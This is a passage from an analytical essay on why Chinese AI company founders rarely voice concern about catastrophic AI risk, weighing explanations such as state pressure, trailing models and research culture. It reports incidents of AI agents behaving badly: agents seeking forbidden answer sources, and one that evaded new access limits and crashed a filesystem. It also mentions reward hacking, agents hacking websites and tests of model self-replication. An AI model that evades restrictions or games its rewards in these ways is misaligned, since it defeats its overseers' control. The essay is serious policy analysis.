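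*In Search of Self-Censorship* measures the share of people who skip a question, which is closer to an executive's silence. People in many authoritarian countries skip questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies do, which casts doubt on the idea that they widely fake support. Self-censorship is higher in regimes without competitive elections for the top office, including China. Within China, people outside the Party and in the lower or middle class seem more reticent, which is nearly the opposite of what Robinson and Tannenberg found. This measure has a weakness similar to the one in the Bayesian example. Under the same pressure, people skip more questions where more of them have something to hide, so we can't use the skip rate to separate fear from private opinion.

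A list experiment on the heads of China's AI companies would not be useful, because there are too few of them. Suppose 40 executives took part, 20 in each group, and their answers had a plausible but invented standard deviation of 0.9 statements. The margin of error would be about 56 percentage points, so an estimate that half of them were worried would be compatible with anything from none to all. With 2,000 respondents, the margin would be about 8 points.

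An executive might not trust the method either. Someone who agreed with every statement on the list would reveal his answer to the sensitive one, and in a group of 40 an official could guess who he was. Using results from the general public instead would be no better. Those surveys asked about support for Xi and the political system, where everyone knows which answer the authorities want. The authorities call for vigilance on AI risk, so a worried executive might hide his view less than a citizen who dislikes Xi, or might hide it from investors but not from officials.

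### A paper with Liang Wenfeng's name on it

Documents written mainly for engineers, employees or investors may give a better idea of what executives believe, because the people writing them have less reason to try to please officials. They still have other reasons to slant what they write.

In September 2026 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026), a technical paper on the system in which it trains and tests AI agents. According to the paper, the system runs millions of sandboxes a day so that agents can use commands and tools without disturbing the company's other machines. Liang Wenfeng is the last of more than 120 authors. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint said the paper bluntly warns that agent behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

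The sentence "Agent execution is untrustworthy" is sixth in the paper's list of seven facts about agents that shaped the design. The list also includes the facts that agents need sandboxes in sudden bursts and that training jobs get interrupted. Engineers often isolate code because they haven't checked it, so someone who had never thought about human extinction could have written the sentence.

The incidents in the paper are more informative than the word. Some agents looked for the answers to their tasks in places they were not supposed to use. After engineers restricted their access, one agent tried to get around the new limits and damaged a filesystem badly enough to shut it down. Other agents accidentally crashed systems with ordinary commands. Huang and colleagues say their access controls solve only part of the problem.

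DeepSeek also treated this as a serious problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model trained with this system, lists "the containment of misbehavior by increasingly capable agents" among the main bottlenecks. That makes it hard to believe that nobody senior at DeepSeek knew of the problem. That same month, Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. DeepSeek's agents were already evading restrictions inside the company, though on a far smaller scale than the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

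DeepSeek had a commercial reason to stop agents from cheating, whatever Liang thinks about catastrophe. Rewarding an agent for finding the answer without solving the problem teaches it to cheat, which spoils the training. Liang may be listed last on the paper because heads of laboratories customarily are, and he may have approved it without weighing every sentence. If, to use invented figures again, 90 per cent of worried founders and 80 per cent of unconcerned ones would have put their names to it, his name raises the probability that he is worried from 50 to only about 53 per cent.

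### Tang Jie's letter to Zhipu's staff

Tang Jie's promise of "extreme safety governance", in a letter to Zhipu's employees, is more personal. Webull, an investment platform, dates the letter to 11 July 2026, six days before Xi spoke about loss of control at the World AI Conference. Tang was therefore not following that speech, although earlier official documents had already made the subject fairly safe to discuss.

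Safety came last of Zhipu's four research priorities, after long tasks, autonomous agents and models that train themselves. Tang wanted constraints that would grow stronger as models became more capable, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. The newspaper translates the fourth priority as "ultimate security governance", while TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) has "extreme safety governance". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

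TechNode reported that Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it reaches a decision, as a major direction for safety research. A company that only wanted to keep its chatbot away from forbidden political topics could do so much more cheaply with filters, so Tang probably had the behaviour of advanced AI at least partly in mind.

The letter was internal, but Tang can hardly have expected it to stay private. The Chinese business outlet LatePost reported it, and TechNode published an English account within two days. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, had sent his own staff a letter about AGI the day before Tang's. Webull says Tang's letter coincided with a new round of fundraising and with the end of the period in which some early shareholders could not sell. Investors deciding whether to keep their shares might be encouraged to hear that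 Zhipu was building something so powerful that it needed extreme safeguards.

Tang also wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure", which someone who wanted to slow down would not normally write. He could still have been worried, since the heads of several American laboratories raced to build AI while warning about it. The letter is good evidence that Tang had thought about the safety of self-improving AI and wanted his staff to work on it, but weaker evidence that he expected a catastrophe if they failed.

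Whether Zhipu follows through on safety research will be easier to judge later. As a listed company, it has to publish accounts, so investors may eventually see how much it spends on this work, unless the accounts combine all research spending in one figure.

### What a prospectus can add

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business in a prospectus. Misleading investors can lead to lawsuits or regulatory penalties, so lawyers have a reason to include dangers that a chief executive would rather not discuss. Anthropic's prospectus flags researchers' "existential" concerns about AI, according to the column in Mint.

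Comparisons with the prospectuses that Zhipu and MiniMax issued for their Hong Kong listings could easily mislead readers about what the founders believe. Risk sections tend to be long because a warning protects the company if something goes wrong, and lawyers often adapt the wording from earlier documents. A sentence about catastrophic harm may therefore be there more because a lawyer was thorough than because a founder was worried. If a prospectus left the subject out, the lawyers may have thought investors would not find it relevant, or they may have followed local practice.

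A Chinese prospectus is also subject to political pressure, because the mainland securities regulator has a role even in Hong Kong listings. The comparison is fair only if the passage is about the same danger. A warning that regulators might punish a company for harmful content concerns a different danger from a warning that people might lose control of its models, even if both are called AI safety.

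The same sentence would also be stronger evidence of private belief from some companies than from others. Dario Amodei had warned about catastrophe for years, so investors could have complained if Anthropic's prospectus had ignored the risk, and they learn little new about him from seeing it there. A plain warning about loss of control would be much more surprising in the prospectus of a company whose founder had never mentioned the subject, and somebody senior would probably have noticed it before publication.

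### Safety research and hiring

The money and staff a company commits are often better evidence of belief than its words, because it has to give them up. Published safety tests are the easiest evidence of this kind to find. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the latest round of testing from Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines whether models persuade one another, how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and whether models replicate themselves when resources are short. It also tests ways to reduce these dangers. Somebody at the laboratory evidently thinks the problems deserve expensive work. But the laboratory is state-backed, and its spending does not show what Liang or Yan believes.

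The label "safety" can also cover work that has little to do with catastrophe. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, has described a line of research called SafeWork as his main effort to build safety into AI from the start. Logogram found that the training of SafeWork's best-known model did not obviously differ from that of an ordinary model, and that much of the other work dealt with hallucinations, checking AI-written code and efficient use of computing power. Counting papers with "safe" in the title would overstate how much of the laboratory's work addresses the worst dangers.

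Counting can also err in the other direction. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Westerners underestimate China's progress on recursive self-improvement partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. A search for English safety vocabulary could miss relevant work for the same reason. In World Journal's *WSJ ：中國同憂AI末日…但首要之務是趕上美國*, she adds that Chinese researchers lack the American habit of assessing their work's effects on society. If a company's staff aren't used to writing such assessments, it will publish few of them even if its founder privately worries about AI risk.

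Hiring can reveal plans that a company has not announced. DeepSeek advertised dozens of jobs after committing in June 2026 to nearly double its workforce. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) concludes that the company wanted an agent able to find weaknesses in software, after Anthropic's Mythos drew attention. Such an agent could help defenders repair their systems or help attackers break in, so a founder might advertise the same jobs out of worry about cyberattacks or simply to catch up with Anthropic.

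Even an exact count of a Chinese company's safety staff would be hard to interpret, because a large *anquan* team may spend most of its time on the content tests that the CAC requires. A better sign of private worry would be work that no regulator or customer had asked for, such as testing whether an unreleased model will deceive its operators. If a founder funded such work and delayed a profitable release because of the results, that would reveal more about his beliefs than most speeches could.

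## Constraint, low concern or both

Writers explain why founders say so little about AI risk in at least five ways, because there are few reliable clues to what founders privately believe. Founders may be afraid of the state. They may see little to worry about because their models trail American ones. They may distrust the Americans who give the warnings, and have a business to protect. They may think the state should decide what AI is for. Or they may come from a research culture in which few people ask about these risks. Several explanations could apply to the same founder, but each leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

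### Fear of the state

Yaqiu Wang makes the fullest case that fear explains why the Chinese debate about AI is quiet. In June 2026, after Donald Trump's visit to China produced an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails", she attributed the quiet to "control, not consent". Her evidence about executives is the treatment of Jack Ma and the Manus founders, but she applies the argument to the whole country. She argues that surveillance makes it harder for people to find one another, communicate and organise, so those who object to AI surveillance struggle to build a movement against it. She wants American negotiators to remember that people in China have concerns beyond Beijing's priorities.

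Wang is a human rights researcher and advocate. She relies on public cases and reports no interviews of her own with founders, so she can say more reliably what the state has done to its critics than what Liang Wenfeng thinks.

If founders say little about AI risk mainly because they fear political consequences, they should sound more alarmed in private than in public. The little that has leaked doesn't show this. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) mentions a transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, and he reports Liang's devotion to building AGI from it. This is weak evidence, because founders have reason to hide doubts from investors. A more serious objection is that official documents have named loss of control as a risk since 2024, which should make the subject safer to raise, but founders have rarely raised it.

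### Models that trail

On 17 September 2026, at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, a reporter asked Eric Xu about the American calls to slow down. Huawei published his answer on 5 October, and the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) summarised it. Xu said that most Chinese models were open, so their progress was fairly transparent. He said that American developers had more computing power and that perhaps only they knew how sophisticated their models were, so people in China might feel the risks less. In his view, Chinese developers needed to speed up until they could feel those risks, and might then come to share the Americans' view.

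Xu was more tentative in the English quotations that Reuters published. According to The Standard, he said that "maybe" Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Stan notes that the New York Post reported this as something they must do. Xu also asked for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

Xu's reasoning is plausible as a description of how people come to worry, but it is odd as an argument about safety, because he treats first-hand experience of a danger as a condition for worrying about it and then recommends seeking that experience. His conclusion also suits Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of the equipment used to train advanced models. But he said the same day that Huawei couldn't make enough of that equipment to meet demand, so faster development would not have increased its sales much in the short run.

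Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of visits in the spring of 2026, provides some of the best direct evidence of low concern. Technicians at Moonshot told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when the company had so little computing power, and one of them worried more about jobs. Their views resemble those of some engineers in the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, who regarded an existential threat as distant. Zilan Qian's suggestion that Americans may simply see more dangerous things supports Xu's premise, and she has no financial interest in chip sales.

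A chip shortage could also leave dangers undetected. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says Chinese developers lack leading chips for safety evaluation as well as for training and running models. A laboratory short of chips may therefore have a weaker model and also know less about what that model can do.

If this explanation is right, concern should rise as the gap closes. Z.ai offers an early test, because it said in August 2026 that it had matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws. The month before, its co-founder Tang Jie had promised staff "extreme safety governance", which fits the explanation, but published reports so far don't mention any public warning from him after the announcement. Z.ai may also have overstated its claim to have matched Mythos.

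This explanation does not account well for dangers that Chinese developers have already encountered. DeepSeek's engineers have described agents evading their restrictions. At another stop on the trip, a developer from a company that Lingua Sinica does not name told the visitors that his team's main challenge was keeping its agent from hacking websites. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report that a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents built on DeepSeek, Kimi and an older Claude model to attack as many as 100 organisations. People can also evidently worry about AI long before their own products give them cause, since Sam Altman wrote about human extinction in 2015, when no company had a model remotely like today's.

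### Distrust of the Americans

Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who rejected Amodei's proposal, thought advanced AI was dangerous, though this was not apparent from Nikkei Asia's short account of his objection. Liu, who worked on the basic computing routines for DeepSeek's V4.1 models, published a long post on WeChat on 14 September 2026. Its title, in Newspim's (2026) Korean translation, means roughly "I had no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday". He wrote that within a year AI had gone from finding documents and bugs for him to reading code and optimising those routines by itself, and that it would soon exceed human ability.

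According to iNews24 (2026), another Korean outlet, he went on to say that humanity had never hesitated to destroy itself. He said that if he gave up, or sabotaged his own model's training to delay it, other companies' models would keep improving and crush him, so he had no choice but to join a brutal arms race. He expected either a communist future of plenty or something like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few people control the best technology. He compared Anthropic gaining control of AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and admitted that he was exaggerating a little.

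The post got more than 100,000 views in two days. On the second day, Liu wrote that he hadn't set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was and that the views in the post were his own. Nobody has reported why he added this. He may have been embarrassed by the attention, or someone at DeepSeek may have spoken to him about the post.

Liu's distrust had a commercial background. Chinese developers have won their following abroad with open-weight models, and a Moonshot researcher told the spring visitors that without open source "no-one knows who we are". According to ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026), Liu said he had stayed at DeepSeek partly because it was committed to publishing powerful AI openly. The head of an open-weight company who called advanced models too dangerous to release would be arguing against releasing his own product. In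 the week of Liu's post, Moonshot had just raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was raising money too.

Chinese companies also had specific grievances. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" in which Chinese open-source technology dominated. Hall, Pan and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that when Amodei then proposed that everyone slow down, some Chinese commentators saw an attempt to hold back competitors who were still behind, a conclusion that a sceptic could reach without censorship.

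If distrust explains what Chinese executives say about AI risk, they would be expected to reject an American-led slowdown but talk more freely about danger when their rivals have nothing to gain from it. So far they have rejected such a slowdown, but they mostly haven't talked more freely, and they said little about catastrophe even in 2024 and 2025, when nobody was asking them to support Amodei. Liu expressed both his fear of AI and his distrust of Anthropic in the same post, which shows that a person can distrust Anthropic and still voice that fear.

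### Questions for the state

The technology writer Afra Wang describes an unspoken social contract under which Chinese companies leave the largest questions to the state. This contract depends on who gets to define the future. In Silicon Valley, she argues, rich AI founders define it, and they feel entitled to tell everyone else that it may be a paradise or a catastrophe. In China, the state defines it and treats the industry as an instrument, "and the instrument does not get to interpret itself". She calls this role of interpreter the "mandate of AI".

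She also connects it with how Chinese researchers picture AGI. Qian has found that they tend to expect it to come from robots and experience of the physical world, whereas Americans expect software to improve itself in a loop. afraw points out that a robot in a factory or a hospital remains a tool, which officials can easily fit into a plan. Officials also do much of the work of interpreting what human control means. The Party's main theory journal published an essay on the subject the day before Xi Jinping's July speech on AI. According to an analyst in DigiChina's collection, the essay's idea of human control seemed to include preserving human judgement and power. A company that adopted that meaning could discuss control at length without mentioning human extinction.

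An executive who accepts the state's mandate thinks AI risk is somebody else's job, while a frightened one has something to say and withholds it. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and afraw doesn't always try. She admired the researchers' "wisdom of what not to say", which describes caution. Yaqiu Wang quotes the passage about the instrument to support her argument about control. The two explanations therefore share some evidence, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

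If companies accept such a division, we would expect them to avoid telling society what to do about AI even when it is safe to do so. Chen Deli did tell society what to do in his speech at Wuzhen, and Eddie Wu's forecast that machines will do nearly all the world's thinking is a sweeping interpretation of what the technology is for. An unwritten contract with such prominent exceptions is hard to disprove, so it is of limited use as an explanation unless someone can predict who will break it.

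### The laboratory visits

afraw was answering an American fellow traveller, Nathan Lambert, who had explained the same behaviour by research culture. Both were on the same nine-day tour of the laboratories in late April and early May 2026. Lambert works on open language models at Ai2, an American research institute, and published his account as Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*.

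Lambert found that far fewer Chinese researchers than American ones had sophisticated opinions about AI's long-term social risks or any drive to influence them. Questions about the economy, or about how models ought to behave, met with what he called "simple confusion". One researcher answered by citing the well-known idea that engineers run China and lawyers run America. Lambert thought the lack of such opinions and ambitions helped the Chinese laboratories, because people without big egos will do dull work that improves a model. He also noticed that China has no equivalent of the podcasts that turn American scientists into stars.

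Many of the people he met were very young. Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, describes in his newsletter Interconnected (2026) doctoral students on internships of a year or two who have full access to data and computing power and do much of the core work. Their average age is in the mid-twenties, and most have not studied abroad. People in that position may reasonably think that the fate of humanity is a matter for their seniors.

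afraw accepted Lambert's observation as "very accurate" but objected to explaining it by a Chinese engineering temperament, which she called culturally essentialist. Her own answer was political, and she had an advantage in giving it, as the only member of the group who had grown up in China. Lambert had by then reconsidered as well. In his first version he put the researchers' reluctance down to "extreme humility". On 7 May he corrected this and wrote that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be structured. The corrected explanation is still about culture, but politics now helps to produce the culture.

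A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories replied that Lambert had been shown its best side, and that Chinese laboratories had real rivalries, which people hid from visitors. The reader thought that building superintelligence required people mature enough to take responsibility for it, but that a pure engineering mindset "and also … power" often overwhelmed such concerns. The reader's identity is unverified, but if the claim is true, at least one person in a profession described as incurious had been thinking about the matter for some time.

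Lingua Sinica's British author was more open about the trip's limits, writing that the hosts wanted to make a good impression and that some meetings took place in conference rooms where sensitive questions would have been out of place. The Beijing News covered the visit and quoted an anonymous source who called it an opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. In one meeting, a Chinese policy expert said that safety researchers were concerned because ordinary individuals could now drive progress in frontier models. When the author asked whether open source worried the expert, the expert paused briefly and said no.

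These four accounts agree on much, but their writers attended many of the same meetings, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Each writer also had a point of view. Lambert wanted open models to thrive, hoped American laboratories would lead, and was grateful to his hosts. The Lingua Sinica account came from someone who was leaving a project that studies Chinese media control and had been testing Chinese models for political restrictions.

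The cultural explanation implies that people with the same training will be quiet wherever they work, but several Chinese professors who came through the same universities have warned of extinction for years. The explanation also applies mainly to researchers, not founders. Founders raise billions of dollars and deal with ministers, and nobody on the trip described them as confused by questions about society.

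### What surveys can add

Public opinion might show whether low concern extends beyond the laboratories. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. But the question doesn't measure fear of catastrophe, because someone who expected large benefits and a small chance of disaster could still say that the benefits outweighed the risks.

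In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 1,028 students directly about catastrophe, split almost evenly between Tsinghua and Peking universities. Both universities supply many of China's AI researchers and future officials. The American figures below come from separate polls of adults, some with slightly different wording.

| Question | Students in China | Adults in the United States |
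|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its harms | 80% agree | 35% agree |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% call it very or somewhat likely |
| Pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Place of misaligned AI among causes of extinction | last | last |

The students put nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics ahead of misaligned AI. Americans gave AI the same place, so this ranking is not strong evidence of low Chinese concern. The gap in the second row is better evidence, although elite students and ordinary adults would probably differ within one country too.

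Thirty-five per cent of the students backed a pause. If 15 heads of Chinese AI companies held the same range of views and stated them freely, the chance that none would support a pause would be 0.65¹⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. The general mood among educated Chinese people therefore cannot alone explain executives' silence on the subject. Commercial interest could explain it, since executives could lose money from a pause while students would lose nothing. Fear of speaking openly could also explain it.

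Yaqiu Wang objects that Chinese optimism should not be taken at face value, because people form their opinions from information the state has filtered. Her objection could mean that respondents hide what they think. Corvino and Li concede the possibility, since the students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. But when the researchers asked which AI risk concerned them most, the students' most common first choice was surveillance or loss of privacy, at 27 per cent. That is about the least comfortable answer they could have given, and it suggests that most were not choosing their words for the police. (They might have had companies in mind rather than the state.)

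Her objection could also mean that the optimism is sincere but rests on missing information, which candid answers would not fix. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times they were comfortable letting their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful. The newspaper does not connect this to missing information, but censors removed posts about autonomous driving crashes, and parents who had seen those posts might have trusted the regulators less and worried more.

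### Other Western readings

The New York Times asked in early 2026 where China's AI "doomers" were. Its Beijing-based reporter found ordinary reasons for optimism: driverless taxis run in more than a dozen cities, most leading chatbots are free, and rapid growth has led people to associate technology with a better life. On politics, the reporter wrote only that officials "may" be silencing pessimists. But the article is mostly about consumers and policymakers, and consumers' enthusiasm for free chatbots is weak evidence of whether the founders who built them worry about AI.

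Jensen Huang of Nvidia went much further at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, where he said that nobody in China talked about AI doom or the end of the world. IT Home quoted the remark approvingly at the end of its article on Xu. The remark is literally false, because Chinese professors talk about extinction in public and Liu wrote to a large audience about humanity destroying itself. It is close to right as a loose description of Chinese company heads.

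Huang hears from many people in the industry, but they have reasons to tell him good news. Most of the laboratories that afraw's group visited showed the group screenshots of compliments from famous Americans, including Huang. A lack of worry in China would also support his own view that Americans worry too much. He told another audience on 15 September that AI needed no new safety laws, and in July he had urged American companies not to fear "excellent" Chinese models.

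Thompson, by contrast, disclaimed any expertise on China. He spent two weeks questioning a dozen experts because he had so often heard that America can't slow down unless China does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that Americans fit every incident into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders look at new evidence without a conclusion already in mind. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, offered what he called a hot take, that Western founders are building the future they read about in science fiction as children. If either is right, the main question may be why Americans talk so much about AI risk.

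Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. In his view, they see themselves as fast followers who expect to use American laboratories' work on the hard problems of alignment and security. The spring visitors came across a small example, a Chinese team whose safety framework for agents drew on the work of METR, an American evaluation group. A founder who reasons this way could believe the danger is real and still see no need to speak, because someone else is working on it. Such silence would be free-riding, which none of the five explanations fully covers.

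### How limits on debate can lower concern

Limits on debate may be one reason Chinese executives are unconcerned about AI risk. People often argue about whether the executives are constrained or unconcerned as though both could not be true.

In an invented example of 100 executives, 40 would come to worry about catastrophe in an open debate and half of those would say so, giving 20 warnings. Under political limits, only 10 come to worry and one in ten of them speaks, giving one warning. If speaking became safe but opinions stayed the same, there would be 5 warnings, a gain of 4. If concern rose to 40 executives but speaking stayed dangerous, there would be 4 warnings, a gain of 3. The other 12 of the 19 missing warnings return only when both change, so in this example no single percentage of the silence can be attributed to fear.

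If these 100 executives answered a private survey honestly, 90 would say they were not worried. But politics would have removed three-quarters of the concern before the survey began, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the result that politics had little to do with their silence.

It is less obvious how this would work in a real laboratory, because the staff know the American arguments well. During the spring visits, people in China were discussing Anthropic's 245-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model they could not use. Censorship can't have lowered their concern much by hiding the arguments for it. A likelier explanation is that they had little use for an opinion. Working out what one thinks about extinction takes effort, and an engineer who can't publish a view, join a campaign or influence the rules may sensibly work on the model instead. After some years of this, engineers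 might well respond to the questions with the confusion that Lambert saw.

Low concern can also make executives less sure what they can safely say. If few of them want to warn about catastrophe, officials never have to decide whether to punish one who does. Founders then have no example of a tolerated warning, and the few who are worried have to guess at the risk from what happened to Jack Ma. Commercial interest strengthens this effect, because a founder with an open model to promote has little reason to test whether officials would punish a warning.

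### Telling the explanations apart

Much of the most commonly cited evidence, such as Liang's rare interviews and Ro Khanna's unanswered letters, is compatible with all five explanations. Other observations are more useful because they are hard to reconcile with at least one explanation.

| Observation | Fits well with | Hard to reconcile with |
|---|---|---|
| Executives rarely mention catastrophe | all five | none |
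| Moonshot staff call safety research "overrated" | trailing models, research culture | fear, though only weakly, since foreigners were listening |
| Liu writes of self-destruction and keeps building | distrust of the Americans | research culture, and to some extent fear |
| Chen asks companies to guard society | none in particular | a division of roles |
| Professors warn of extinction | fear and a division of roles, since they have less at stake and advise the state | research culture |
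| Executives were quiet before anyone proposed pacing | fear, trailing models, a division of roles, research culture | distrust as the main cause |
| DeepSeek's agents already evade restrictions | none in particular | trailing models |

Liu's post is only partial evidence that fear does not limit what executives say, because he is an employee and attacked companies that the state press was attacking that same week. It would have been stronger evidence if he had written the same thing about DeepSeek.

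Researchers who trained in China and now work at American laboratories would make a better comparison than anyone in the table, but nobody seems to have counted how often they speak about catastrophic risk from AI. If they do so as often as their American colleagues, Chinese research culture can't be the main reason so little is said about it in China. A lower rate would make culture a more plausible explanation, although some of these researchers have relatives in China and may be cautious on their behalf.
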